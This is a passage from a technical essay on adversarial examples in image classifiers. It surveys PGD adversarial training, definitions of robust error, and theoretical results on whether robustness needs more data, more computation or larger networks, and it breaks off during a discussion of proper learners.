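# Do adversarial examples come from too little data or too little computation?

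## Adversarial examples and four explanations for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The input is usually an image, and the classifier is usually a neural network, which is a function with p adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training fits to n labelled examples. Christian Szegedy and colleagues coined the term in 2013, after finding pairs of images that people could not tell apart but that networks labelled differently. Researchers had studied the same problem in spam filters years earlier. The errors are puzzling because Szegedy's networks classified almost every ordinary image correctly. Some researchers think that a network without such errors exists and that training fails to find it because there are too few examples, there is too little computation or the network being trained is too small. Others have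 argued that no such network can exist.

Experiments on adversarial examples often use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the input dimension d is 3,072. Each value runs from 0 to 255, and the usual attacker can change every value by up to 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The perturbation set is the set of all changes the attacker can make. If the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this set contains every change of size at most the radius ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by its largest single coordinate.

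Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set or, in experiments, under every attack tried. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reported a standard accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network. Their network trained to resist attacks had a standard accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. Ordinary networks do far worse under attack. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a crude one-step attack with a much larger radius than the CIFAR-10 attacks reduced one network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

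The small changes that make an adversarial example can be visible, as long as the picture still shows the same thing or everyone assumes it does. In human trials reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted changes of size 8/255 more than 80% of the time.

### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

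$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst change δ in the perturbation set S for an image x with label y. The outer minimum is over networks. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

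1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, holding the parameters fixed. Its sign at each coordinate tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge (the "projection").
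5. Repeat from the second step.

On CIFAR-10, the attack took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8. A pixel value of 120 in the original image might be randomly shifted to 125, step to 127 and then to 129, and be moved back to 128, the limit of the radius. The training algorithm then updates the parameters as usual, using the attacked images in place of the originals. Each parameter update requires seven additional gradients for the attack, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

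Danskin's theorem guarantees that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss still fell steadily in training. It is less certain how close the attack comes to the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests that gradient attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses. An isolated worse point could still exist, so measured robust accuracy is always an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

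### Which label counts as correct

The definition of robust accuracy hides a choice. Suppose an attacker changes x into z. Should the classifier h give z the label that x had, or the label that z now deserves? With c for the true labelling and B for the set of inputs within ε of x, the two versions of robust error are:

$$\text{original label kept:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists\, z \in B_\varepsilon(x):\; h(z) \neq c(x)\big]$$

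$$\text{true label of the changed input:}\quad \Pr_x\big[\exists\, z \in B_\varepsilon(x):\; h(z) \neq c(z)\big]$$

The two definitions of robust error agree if no allowed perturbation can change the true label. Otherwise they can disagree completely. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the label of a string of bits depends on whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of ones. Flipping one of those bits changes the correct label, so a perfect classifier has a robust error of 100% if its predictions are compared with the original label and 0% if they are compared with the true label of the perturbed string.

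Less contrived rules show a gap too. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied rules that output 1 only when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true rule has five bits on its list and the learned rule has fifty. On random inputs, an attacker needs about 25 flips on average to make the learned rule's output differ from the original label, so the learned rule looks robust. But six flips always suffice to make its output differ from the true label of the altered input. The attacker sets the true rule's five bits to 1, which makes the true label 1, and if the learned rule doesn't already output 0, flips one of its other bits to 0.

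Diochnos and colleagues argue for the true-label version, as do Gourdeau and colleagues, because only that version guarantees that an attack has produced a mistake. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that changed inputs normally come without labels, so nobody can measure robustness this way. Researchers who experiment on images keep the original label and assume that the radius is too small to change the true one.

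That assumption may not always hold, even at 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an attacked picture of a house that both a network and most of an audience labelled a road. This is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the test was informal, the audience chose from a short list of answers, and the tiny pictures came from CIFAR-100 rather than CIFAR-10. But if the attack did turn the house into a road, the scoring counted a correct answer as an error.

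Some theorems use another criterion, which requires only that the classifier give different answers for x and z, regardless of their true labels. This criterion will matter for the claim that robustness is impossible.

### The four explanations

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known learning algorithm produces vulnerable classifiers:

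- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
- The available data are enough to identify one, but the computation is intractable.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Jerry Li's course notes *Lecture 11* (2019) present the same four explanations as four "worlds". Bubeck and colleagues favoured the computational explanation and proved that tasks fitting it can exist.

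People discussing this list tend to confuse three kinds of complexity. The first is sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs when computation is unlimited. A learner that tries every classifier in a huge family may need few examples but an absurd amount of time. The second is the computation needed to find a good classifier once the learner has enough examples. Computational hardness in this sense concerns how that computation grows with d, so the eightfold increase in computation from adversarial training is not a sign of hardness. The third is the network size p needed to express a robust function, whether or not anyone can find that function.

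The list does not include network size as a separate explanation. The claim that no robust classifier exists covers all possible functions, so it can be false even if no network with a given design and parameter count is robust. Mądry and colleagues ran into this limit with their smallest networks, which learned to classify well with ordinary training but gave every image the same label under PGD training.

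Bubeck and colleagues call the four possibilities mutually exclusive, which is true once the task, the perturbation radius, the amount of data and the kind of network are fixed. Changing any of these can change which possibility holds, as a toy task shows. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, mostly in 500 dimensions. A trivial robust solution is to measure each point's distance from the centre and set a threshold between 1 and 1.3.

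One network tested squares its 1,000 hidden values and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. The boundary is perfect if all 500 of its axis coefficients fall in the right range. Training on 50 million fresh points produced a perfect boundary. With one million points, 325 of the 500 coefficients were wrong and adversarial examples appeared, although the estimated error rate on ordinary points was around 10⁻²⁰. The adversarial examples in this case seem to have come from too little data.

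In 2,000 dimensions, a network with the same 1,000 hidden values was too small for any perfect solution, yet its ordinary error rate was still negligible. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network in 500 dimensions from a perfect solution and kept training, the average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples came back within about 1,000 steps. More computation of this kind makes the problem worse, and the fault lies in the training objective.

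The explanations are probably even more mixed for real images. Some images may be so ambiguous that no classifier could classify them reliably under attack, while for others, more training examples of their class may be enough. Data and computation can also substitute for each other, since a search that is infeasible with few examples may become easy with many. It seems more sensible to ask how much of the gap between 45.8% and 100% each explanation accounts for than to pick one.

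### Does a robust classifier exist at all?

For some tasks, provably no robust classifier exists. In a simple example from Li's notes, two classes of points form bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions, each with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and their centres differ by 2√(log d)/√d per coordinate. With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, that is about a tenth of a standard deviation. These small differences add up across the coordinates, so the best classifier errs on only about 0.2% of points. But an attacker who may shift each coordinate by that much can move one cloud exactly onto the other, and if the shifted points keep their original labels, no classifier can then do better than a coin toss.

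Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make a much broader argument in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They assume that a generator g produces each image from a latent vector, a list of k random numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. Any classifier of images then divides the latent space into regions, one per class. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a region holds half the probability, the points within distance t of it hold at least Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If there are two classes and each region holds half the probability, at least 95% of latent vectors lie within distance 2 of a vector that the classifier labels differently.

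A typical latent vector has length about √k. With k = 100 a move of 2 is a fifth of that length, and with k = 10,000 it is a fiftieth. To get back to images, Fawzi and colleagues need g to be smooth. Let L now stand for its Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If no class takes up more than half the images, then for a change of size η:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some change of size at most } \eta \text{ alters the answer}\big] \;\geq\; 1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

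The right-hand side does not depend on the classifier, so if images come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, every classifier is fragile, including the human visual system.

Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with k = 100 to CIFAR-10 and calculated from the bound that any classifier can be flipped on a quarter of images by a change of at most 10% of the image's length. The measured figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.2%, fifty times smaller. The usual benchmark radius is between the two. It allows every value to move by 8, which changes an image by about 6% of its length when values are typically around 128. At that radius, the bound guarantees flips on fewer than a quarter of images, but attackers beat the network of Mądry and colleagues on more than half, so most of that failure needs some other explanation.

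The bound also concerns changes in the classifier's answer, and Diochnos and colleagues observe that a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong. For a perfect classifier, the inequality shows only that pictures of different classes lie close together.

Gilmer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting true errors on their spheres. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d. For a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, that distance is roughly 0.1, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart. The distance is so small because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near any equator. Even if all the errors are packed around one pole, the patch must stretch almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. Diochnos and colleagues proved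 a similar result for random strings of bits, where flipping about 117 bits out of 10,000 is enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

Both results start from a classifier that already makes some errors. They reduce the question of why adversarial examples exist to why any errors remain, and on the spheres a classifier with none is easy to write down. The geometry also doesn't carry over cleanly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate. So the digits would allow a classifier with about the same error rate whose errors lie about five times as far away. A recent textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also judges that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical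 adversarial examples by itself.

The most common reply to the impossibility claim is that people classify images robustly, so a robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues give this reply and infer that any generator that fits real images may have a Lipschitz constant too large for Fawzi and colleagues' bound to meaningfully limit robustness. Fawzi and colleagues had already accepted that if human vision is robust, natural images do not come from a smooth, very high-dimensional generator.

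It's a good reply, but it proves less than it seems to, because it is partly true by definition. The "correct" label of a photograph is whatever people say it shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody could construct an adversarial example for humans if "wrong" meant departing from human judgement. They instead treated the original image's label as correct, and showed 38 people attacked images for about 63 milliseconds, with pixel values changed by up to 32 on the 255 scale. The attacks were designed against networks, but they also pushed people towards the wrong answer.

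The effect shrinks when people have unlimited viewing time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one picture and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat. Changing pixel values by as little as 2 out of 255 shifted the choices by a few percentage points, a much weaker effect than mistaking one object for another. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers.

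All of these tests used attacks computed on networks, because PGD needs gradients and nobody can compute the gradient of a person. Attacks computed on networks that are better substitutes for people have disrupted human judgements more. According to *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), small changes computed on ordinary networks leave human judgements stable, while changes of the same size computed on adversarially trained networks strongly disrupt them and can steer people towards a chosen category. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), Guo, Lee and colleagues attacked the activity of visual neurons in primates directly and found the neurons about as easy to disturb as adversarially trained networks. Human error on attacked CIFAR-10 images is measurable and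 above zero.

People still seem to be much more robust than any ordinary network, which makes it hard to believe that robust classification is impossible for everyday photographs at small radii. But this doesn't show what resources robustness requires. Li remarks that brains have had far longer to get good at recognising images, and that they compute differently. Human vision took evolution and a childhood to develop, so its robustness is compatible with a shortage of data, with intractable computation, and with networks that are too small.

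## Simple data models in which robustness needs more examples

If a robust classifier exists for everyday photographs, training may fail to find it because the training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) made this explanation precise in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so they defined two much simpler distributions and worked out how many examples a learner with unlimited computation would need.

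### The Gaussian model

An input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 form a Gaussian cloud centred on a vector θ, and inputs labelled −1 form the same cloud centred on −θ. (θ is now a class centre, not the parameters of a network.) With g for a vector of independent standard normal numbers, the model is:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad \|\theta\|_2 = \sqrt{d}, \qquad \sigma \text{ of order } d^{1/4}$$

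Since θ has length √d, its coordinates are typically around 1. In 10,000 dimensions d^(1/4) is 10, so the noise in each coordinate can be several times larger than the signal. The weak evidence from each coordinate adds up, as in the earlier example of two clouds.

The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from n labelled examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved three theorems about this task, for suitable constants in the noise level:

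- One example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector w, and labels new inputs by the sign of w·x.
- Averaging n such vectors gives a robust error of at most 1% in the ℓ∞ norm if n is at least 64ε²√d, for radii up to ε = 1/4. For very small radii, up to d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.
- If θ is random and n is below roughly ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a robust error of 1/2.

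For a fixed radius, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like √d, up to a logarithmic factor, while standard accuracy needs only one. The lower bound applies to every algorithm, so a better network or longer training can't reduce the number of examples below it.

### Why no algorithm escapes the lower bound

The proof draws θ from a standard normal distribution, so θ has length close to √d. It bounds the robust error averaged over θ, training sets and new inputs.

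1. Swap the order of the averages. Rather than fixing θ and averaging over training sets, fix the training set and average over every θ that could have produced it. The classifier depends only on the training set, so it is now a fixed function.
2. Compute the posterior distribution of θ, meaning its distribution given the training set. If z̄ is the average of the examples multiplied by their labels, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean μ = n z̄/(n + σ²). Given only the training set, new inputs labelled +1 form a Gaussian cloud around μ, and those labelled −1 form an identical cloud around −μ.
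3. Shift both clouds onto the origin. If no coordinate of μ is larger than ε, the attacker may subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. The two clouds then coincide. If the classifier labels a share q of the merged cloud −1, it gets q of the positive inputs and 1 − q of the negative inputs wrong, which averages to 1/2 for any q.
4. Check that μ is small enough. Each coordinate of μ has a standard deviation of √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. All of them stay below ε with probability at least 1 − 1/d if n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d). Since σ² is of order √d, this is the bound in the theorem.

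The attacker in this proof erases only what can be learned about θ from the training set, which is very little in any single coordinate when n is small. The coordinates of θ are around 1 and ε is smaller, so the true classes remain well apart and anyone who knew θ could still classify robustly.

The perturbation depends only on the training set and the input's label, so the same perturbation works against every learner trained on those examples. Similarly, real networks often misclassify adversarial images made for other networks. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that every classifier would fail in the same way if the class centres moved by μ between training and testing, even if nobody tampered with individual inputs.

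### A worked example

For a linear rule, which answers with the sign of w·x, there is an exact formula for robust accuracy. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state it for general perturbation sets. In the ℓ∞ case it becomes:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta \;-\; \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

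Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w. The attacker lowers the score most by pushing every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, a drop of ε‖w‖₁. Setting ε to 0 gives the standard accuracy.

Take d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ equal to 1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can move each coordinate by a tenth of its noise, or a quarter of the distance between the two class centres. If the learner averages n examples, typical values are:

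| Examples averaged | w·θ | ε‖w‖₁ | σ‖w‖₂ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | 99.996% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | 1,350 | nearly 100% | 29% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 940 | nearly 100% | 99.6% |
| 25 | 10,000 | 5,800 | 710 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With four examples, the robust accuracy typically varies by five or six percentage points depending on which four the learner happens to get.

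With one example, each weight is the true value of 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The weights have an average size of about 4, and 42% of them have the wrong sign. These errors hardly matter on an ordinary input, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input and the errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can use the sign of each weight to choose which way to change each input coordinate, so that the effects all add up, including those from weights that are mostly noise. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in the weights to a standard deviation of 1. The signal w·θ stays the same, while the attacker's effect on the classifier's output falls from about twice the signal to a little over half of it.

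The all-ones centre also shows why the lower bound needs a random θ. A learner that assumed all the coordinates of θ were equal could estimate their common value to within about 0.05 by averaging the 10,000 coordinates of a single example, which is enough to reach nearly 100% robust accuracy. The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for most values of θ, but not one whose built-in assumptions happen to suit a particular θ.

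Even for a random θ, the best rule improves on plain averaging. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) derived the exact minimum robust error for every n, which removes the log d gap between the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues. The best rule is still linear, but it ignores coordinates of θ whose estimates are smaller than ε, because the attacker can erase them, and shrinks the other estimates by ε before using them as weights.

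With a random θ and the table's values of d, σ and ε, the best rule's robust accuracy is about 57% with one example and 97% with four. Averaging gets roughly the same robust accuracies as in the table. So robustness needs extra data here, since one example gives almost perfect standard accuracy but at best about 57% robust accuracy. However, much of the gap in the table comes from a poor choice of learning rule.

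### A model in which the kind of classifier matters

When Schmidt and colleagues were writing, networks had reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST at large perturbation radii, which seems to conflict with the Gaussian theorem. Most MNIST pixels are almost fully black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution, the Bernoulli model, uses only the values +1 and −1. One class has the pattern θ and the other has −θ. Each pixel of an input independently matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ.

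To reach a standard error of 1%, one example is again enough if τ is at least of order d^(−1/4). In 10,000 dimensions, τ = 0.123 is enough, at which each pixel matches its class pattern only 62% of the time.

Linear rules need more examples to be robust here, just as they do in the Gaussian model. The rule that uses the true pattern θ as its weights has an average score of 2τd on a correctly labelled input, and an attacker can lower that score by εd. With τ = 0.123, the attacker can make this rule misclassify about half of all inputs at ε = 0.25, and nearly all of them once ε passes 3τ, or about 0.37. Schmidt and colleagues proved that beyond 3τ every linear rule has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it has. At smaller radii, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²d / log d examples. When ε is comparable to τ, that is again about √d, ignoring the logarithm.

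Rounding the input before applying the linear rule removes the need for extra examples. Each value becomes +1 if it is zero or more and −1 otherwise. An attacker with a radius below 1 can't change the sign of any value, so rounding restores the original input exactly. Robust error then equals standard error, and one example is enough for both. Rounding does not help in the Gaussian model, because its values are spread over a continuous range and the classifier can't tell which ones were changed.

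This theory makes a prediction about real networks, which Schmidt and colleagues tested. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer and trained it on subsets of the data of different sizes. For pixel values x between 0 and 1, the layer outputs two numbers:

$$\max(0,\; x-\varepsilon) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\; x-(1-\varepsilon))$$

The first output stays at zero when an attacker brightens a black pixel by up to ε. The second is zero unless the pixel is nearly white. Networks with this layer needed far fewer examples to reach good robust accuracy. At ε = 0.1, the layer brought robustness close to the best then known, with no other change to the network or the training algorithm.

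The original network could have learned these filters, and fixing them only reduced what it could express. The improvement must therefore have come from building in a fact about the data that the network would otherwise have needed examples to learn. However, PGD has no gradient to follow in a flat region, so the measured robustness may be somewhat too high at radii larger than the threshold.

The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts for pictures with many intermediate shades. But the filters would probably have failed on colour photographs under almost any theory, so this is weaker evidence than the MNIST result and doesn't show that CIFAR-10 behaves like the Gaussian model. The MNIST result shows that a better-suited classifier can fix what looks like a shortage of data.

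### Sharper results for Gaussian and linear classifiers

Schmidt and colleagues studied a narrow range of settings, with little noise relative to the separation between the classes. Dan and colleagues removed most of these restrictions. Their noise can have any covariance, which the learner need not know, and their perturbation set can be any closed convex set that is symmetric about zero. They measured excess error, the learner's robust error minus the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, and found that for the best learner it is of order:

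$$e^{-r^2/8}\cdot \frac{d}{n}$$

The attacker shifts the two class centres as close together as the perturbation set allows, and r is the distance left between them in units of noise. Without an attacker the formula is the same, except that r is the original distance. Both kinds of excess error therefore fall in proportion to d/n, and robust learning is harder only because the attack makes r smaller.

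The increase in excess error depends heavily on how far the attacker can move inputs. Suppose each centre is 5 noise units from the origin and the attacker can move an input by up to a fixed Euclidean distance, the radius. Under this formula, a radius of 0.2 multiplies the excess error by about 2.7, and a radius of 2 multiplies it by about 3,000. Both excess errors may still be tiny in absolute terms, since the classes barely overlap before the attack.

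The direction of the signal also matters. In the earlier example of two clouds, a small ℓ∞ change could erase the signal because it was spread evenly over all d coordinates. Dan and colleagues show that the same change barely weakens a signal of the same length that lies in a single coordinate, although the two tasks are equally easy without an attacker.

Dan and colleagues also found that plain averaging can fail to reach the lowest robust error even with unlimited data. As n grows, it converges to the rule that is best without an attacker, which is generally not the rule that is best with one. In their simulation with 50 dimensions, its excess error levelled off above zero while their own estimator's kept falling.

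In all these Gaussian models the classes overlap, so part of the difference between standard and robust error remains no matter how much data there is. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied the case where some linear rule has no robust error. They constructed distributions on which every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least order d/n, while a standard algorithm gets an ordinary error of order 1/n. This gap is a factor of d, larger than the √d found by Schmidt and colleagues.

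Robustness needs more examples in these distributions because the classes are only just far enough apart. Many linear rules separate the classes, but only one still does so after the attacker perturbs the inputs, and the learner has to see inputs near the edges of the classes to find it. If the classes are further apart than robustness requires, by a margin γ, the dependence on dimension disappears. A simple form of adversarial training then has a robust error of order D²/(γ²n), where D is the diameter of the data and n is the number of training examples. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that many real tasks seem to have well-separated classes. If the extra margin is large in those tasks, this explanation is much weaker for linear rules.

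Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derived exact accuracies for adversarially trained linear rules when n and d grow together in a fixed ratio. They found a critical value of n/d below which some linear rule almost certainly classifies every training example correctly even under attack. Above it, almost certainly no linear rule does. A perfect robust fit to the training data may therefore only mean that there are few examples per dimension. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that Dohmatob has since derived error bounds for linear rules that are optimal up to logarithmic factors, using the best robust linear rule as the benchmark.

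Robustness also needs more examples when a network learns a task from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified transformer that reads N labelled examples of a new Gaussian task and then classifies an attacked input. After adversarial training on many related tasks, the transformer approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks as N grows, even though the N examples are unattacked. It still needs more examples for robust prediction than for standard prediction at the same excess error. After ordinary training, it never reaches the lowest robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples, so the training objective matters as well as the data in this model too.

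### From Gaussian clouds to photographs

Theorems about specially chosen distributions show that robustness can require more examples than ordinary accuracy. In the Gaussian model, a classifier can be almost perfect on ordinary inputs and still fail under attack, even when neither the algorithm nor the network is flawed. A robust classifier can exist even though the training set contains too little information to identify it. These results apply to particular distributions, so they are compatible with *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), which proves that robustness adds nothing to bounds that must hold for every distribution.

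The theorems cannot show that photographs have such a gap. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) surveyed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and warn that most formal results rest on simple synthetic distributions with unrealistic assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that their lower bound may not apply to images, either because images have much less noise than the model assumes or because an algorithm could work for the patterns that occur in real images while failing for most others. Convolutional networks already have some suitable assumptions built in. For example, they treat a shape in one corner like the same shape in another.

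Dimension is also a weak guide to how many examples robustness needs on CIFAR-10, where √d is only about 55 and the constants and logarithms in the theorems matter as much as √d does. With σ² = 55 and ε = 1/4, the explicit lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies only when the number of examples n is below about 0.05, so it doesn't rule out robust learning from a single example.

Bhagoji and colleagues give an exact result for Gaussian data. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 4.8, one example gives about 99% standard accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, the best learner needs four examples at ε = 0.25 and nine at ε = 0.5. Nine times the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would be 450,000, which is feasible to collect. But the multiplier of nine applies to the Gaussian model, and photographs of cats and dogs have no single centre or noise level from which to calculate a multiplier.

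## How many examples robust learning needs in general

Learning theory also gives bounds on the number of examples that hold for any data distribution, unlike the bounds for the Gaussian model. Some depend only on how many classifiers the learner can choose from, and others only on how varied those classifiers are. Two papers from 2026 established the best possible bound based on variety, which is the same with or without an attacker, up to a constant factor.

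### Choosing from a finite family

Suppose a learner has a finite family F of classifiers and knows that at least one of them is robust on the task. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner can then find a robust one with a number of examples proportional to log|F|. It does so by robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which picks the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set. RERM is an idealised form of adversarial training, with a perfect attacker and a perfect search over classifiers.

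The argument is short if some classifier in the family makes no robust errors at all:

1. Call a classifier bad if its robust error is above 1%. A bad classifier passes one random training example, meaning that it makes no robust error there, with probability below 0.99, so it passes n of them with probability below 0.99ⁿ.
2. The probability that at least one bad classifier passes all n examples is at most |F| × 0.99ⁿ. This step is the union bound, which just adds up the individual probabilities.
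3. With a million classifiers and 1,833 examples, the total is about 1%.
4. RERM picks a classifier that passes every example, so with 99% probability it picks a good one.

Doubling the size of the family of classifiers adds only 69 examples. The attacker affects only what counts as an error. Each training example is still a single pass-or-fail test of each classifier, so the number of changes available to the attacker doesn't affect how many examples are needed.

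If the best classifier in the family has a robust error of e, and the learner is content with e + α, the number of examples needed is at most of order:

$$\frac{e+\alpha}{\alpha^2}\,\log|F|$$

Bubeck and colleagues apply this to the Gaussian model by treating it as a set of 2^d candidate distributions, roughly one for each way of choosing the signs of the centre's coordinates. The logarithm of 2^d is proportional to d, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. This grows faster than the √d that Schmidt and colleagues needed, but the argument doesn't require Gaussians and works for any 2^d candidates that each have a robust classifier. Because the argument is so general, its bound is very loose. With d = 3,072 and a target of 1%, the calculation above gives about 212,000 examples, whereas nine were enough for the best learner in the Gaussian example at the end of the previous section.

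Real tasks don't come from a finite list, so Bubeck and colleagues handle an infinite set of candidate distributions by choosing finitely many of them so that every candidate is close to a chosen one. Two distributions count as close if moving a small share of the probability anywhere, and the rest only a short distance, turns one into the other. The first kind of move adds a little robust error, and the second slightly reduces the radius, so the learned classifier resists slightly smaller changes than the best one does.

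If each class of images comes from a neural network that turns random numbers into pictures, or lies close to the output of one, the number of examples needed grows at most roughly in proportion to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. This bound rules out exponential growth for such distributions, and Bubeck and colleagues present it as evidence against the explanation that robustness needs too much data. But for a generator with a million weights and ten layers, the bound is in the tens of millions before dividing by the target error, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

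### Measuring an infinite class

Most classes of classifiers are infinite, so log|F| gives no useful bound on the number of examples they need. The usual replacement is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

A threshold rule answers 1 when a number is at least a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The input 5 gets the label 1 if t = 4 and 0 if t = 6. But no threshold can give the smaller of two numbers, such as 5 and 8, the label 1 and the larger the label 0, so v = 1. Rules that answer 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it can label two numbers in all four ways. With three numbers, they can't give the outer two the label 1 and the middle one the label 0, so v = 2. For the linear rules of the previous section, which answer with the sign of w·x, v = d.

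Without an attacker, the VC dimension v of a class of classifiers determines how many examples a learner needs if it must work for every distribution. When some classifier in the class makes no errors, reaching a target error of α takes on the order of v/α examples. A learner that picks any classifier in the class that fits the training set needs at most a logarithmic factor more examples.

### Why fitting the attacked training set can fail

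That recipe can fail when there is an attacker. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) constructs a class with v = 1 on which every proper learner, including RERM, can fail however many examples it gets. A proper learner is one that must output a member of the class.

A small version of their construction has six images, all with the true label +1, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. The class contains one classifier for each pair of images, 15 in all. Each classifier has two flaws, one in the perturbation set of each image in its pair. It outputs −1 at its flaws and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers share a flaw, and no flaw is at an original image, so every classifier has perfect standard accuracy.

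This class has v = 1. Labeling two points in all four ways requires one classifier that outputs −1 at both and another that outputs −1 at only the first. But if the two points are flaws of the same classifier, no classifier outputs −1 at just one of them, and if they are flaws of different classifiers, none outputs −1 at both.

Now suppose only four of the six images ever occur, each equally often, and the learner sees two examples. One classifier is perfectly robust, the one whose flaws are near the two images that never occur. The learner can avoid flaws near the images it has seen. If it saw two different images, its classifier must still have flaws near two of the other four, and it can't tell which of those four occur. On average, one of the flaws will be near an image that occurs, which gives a robust error of 1/4.

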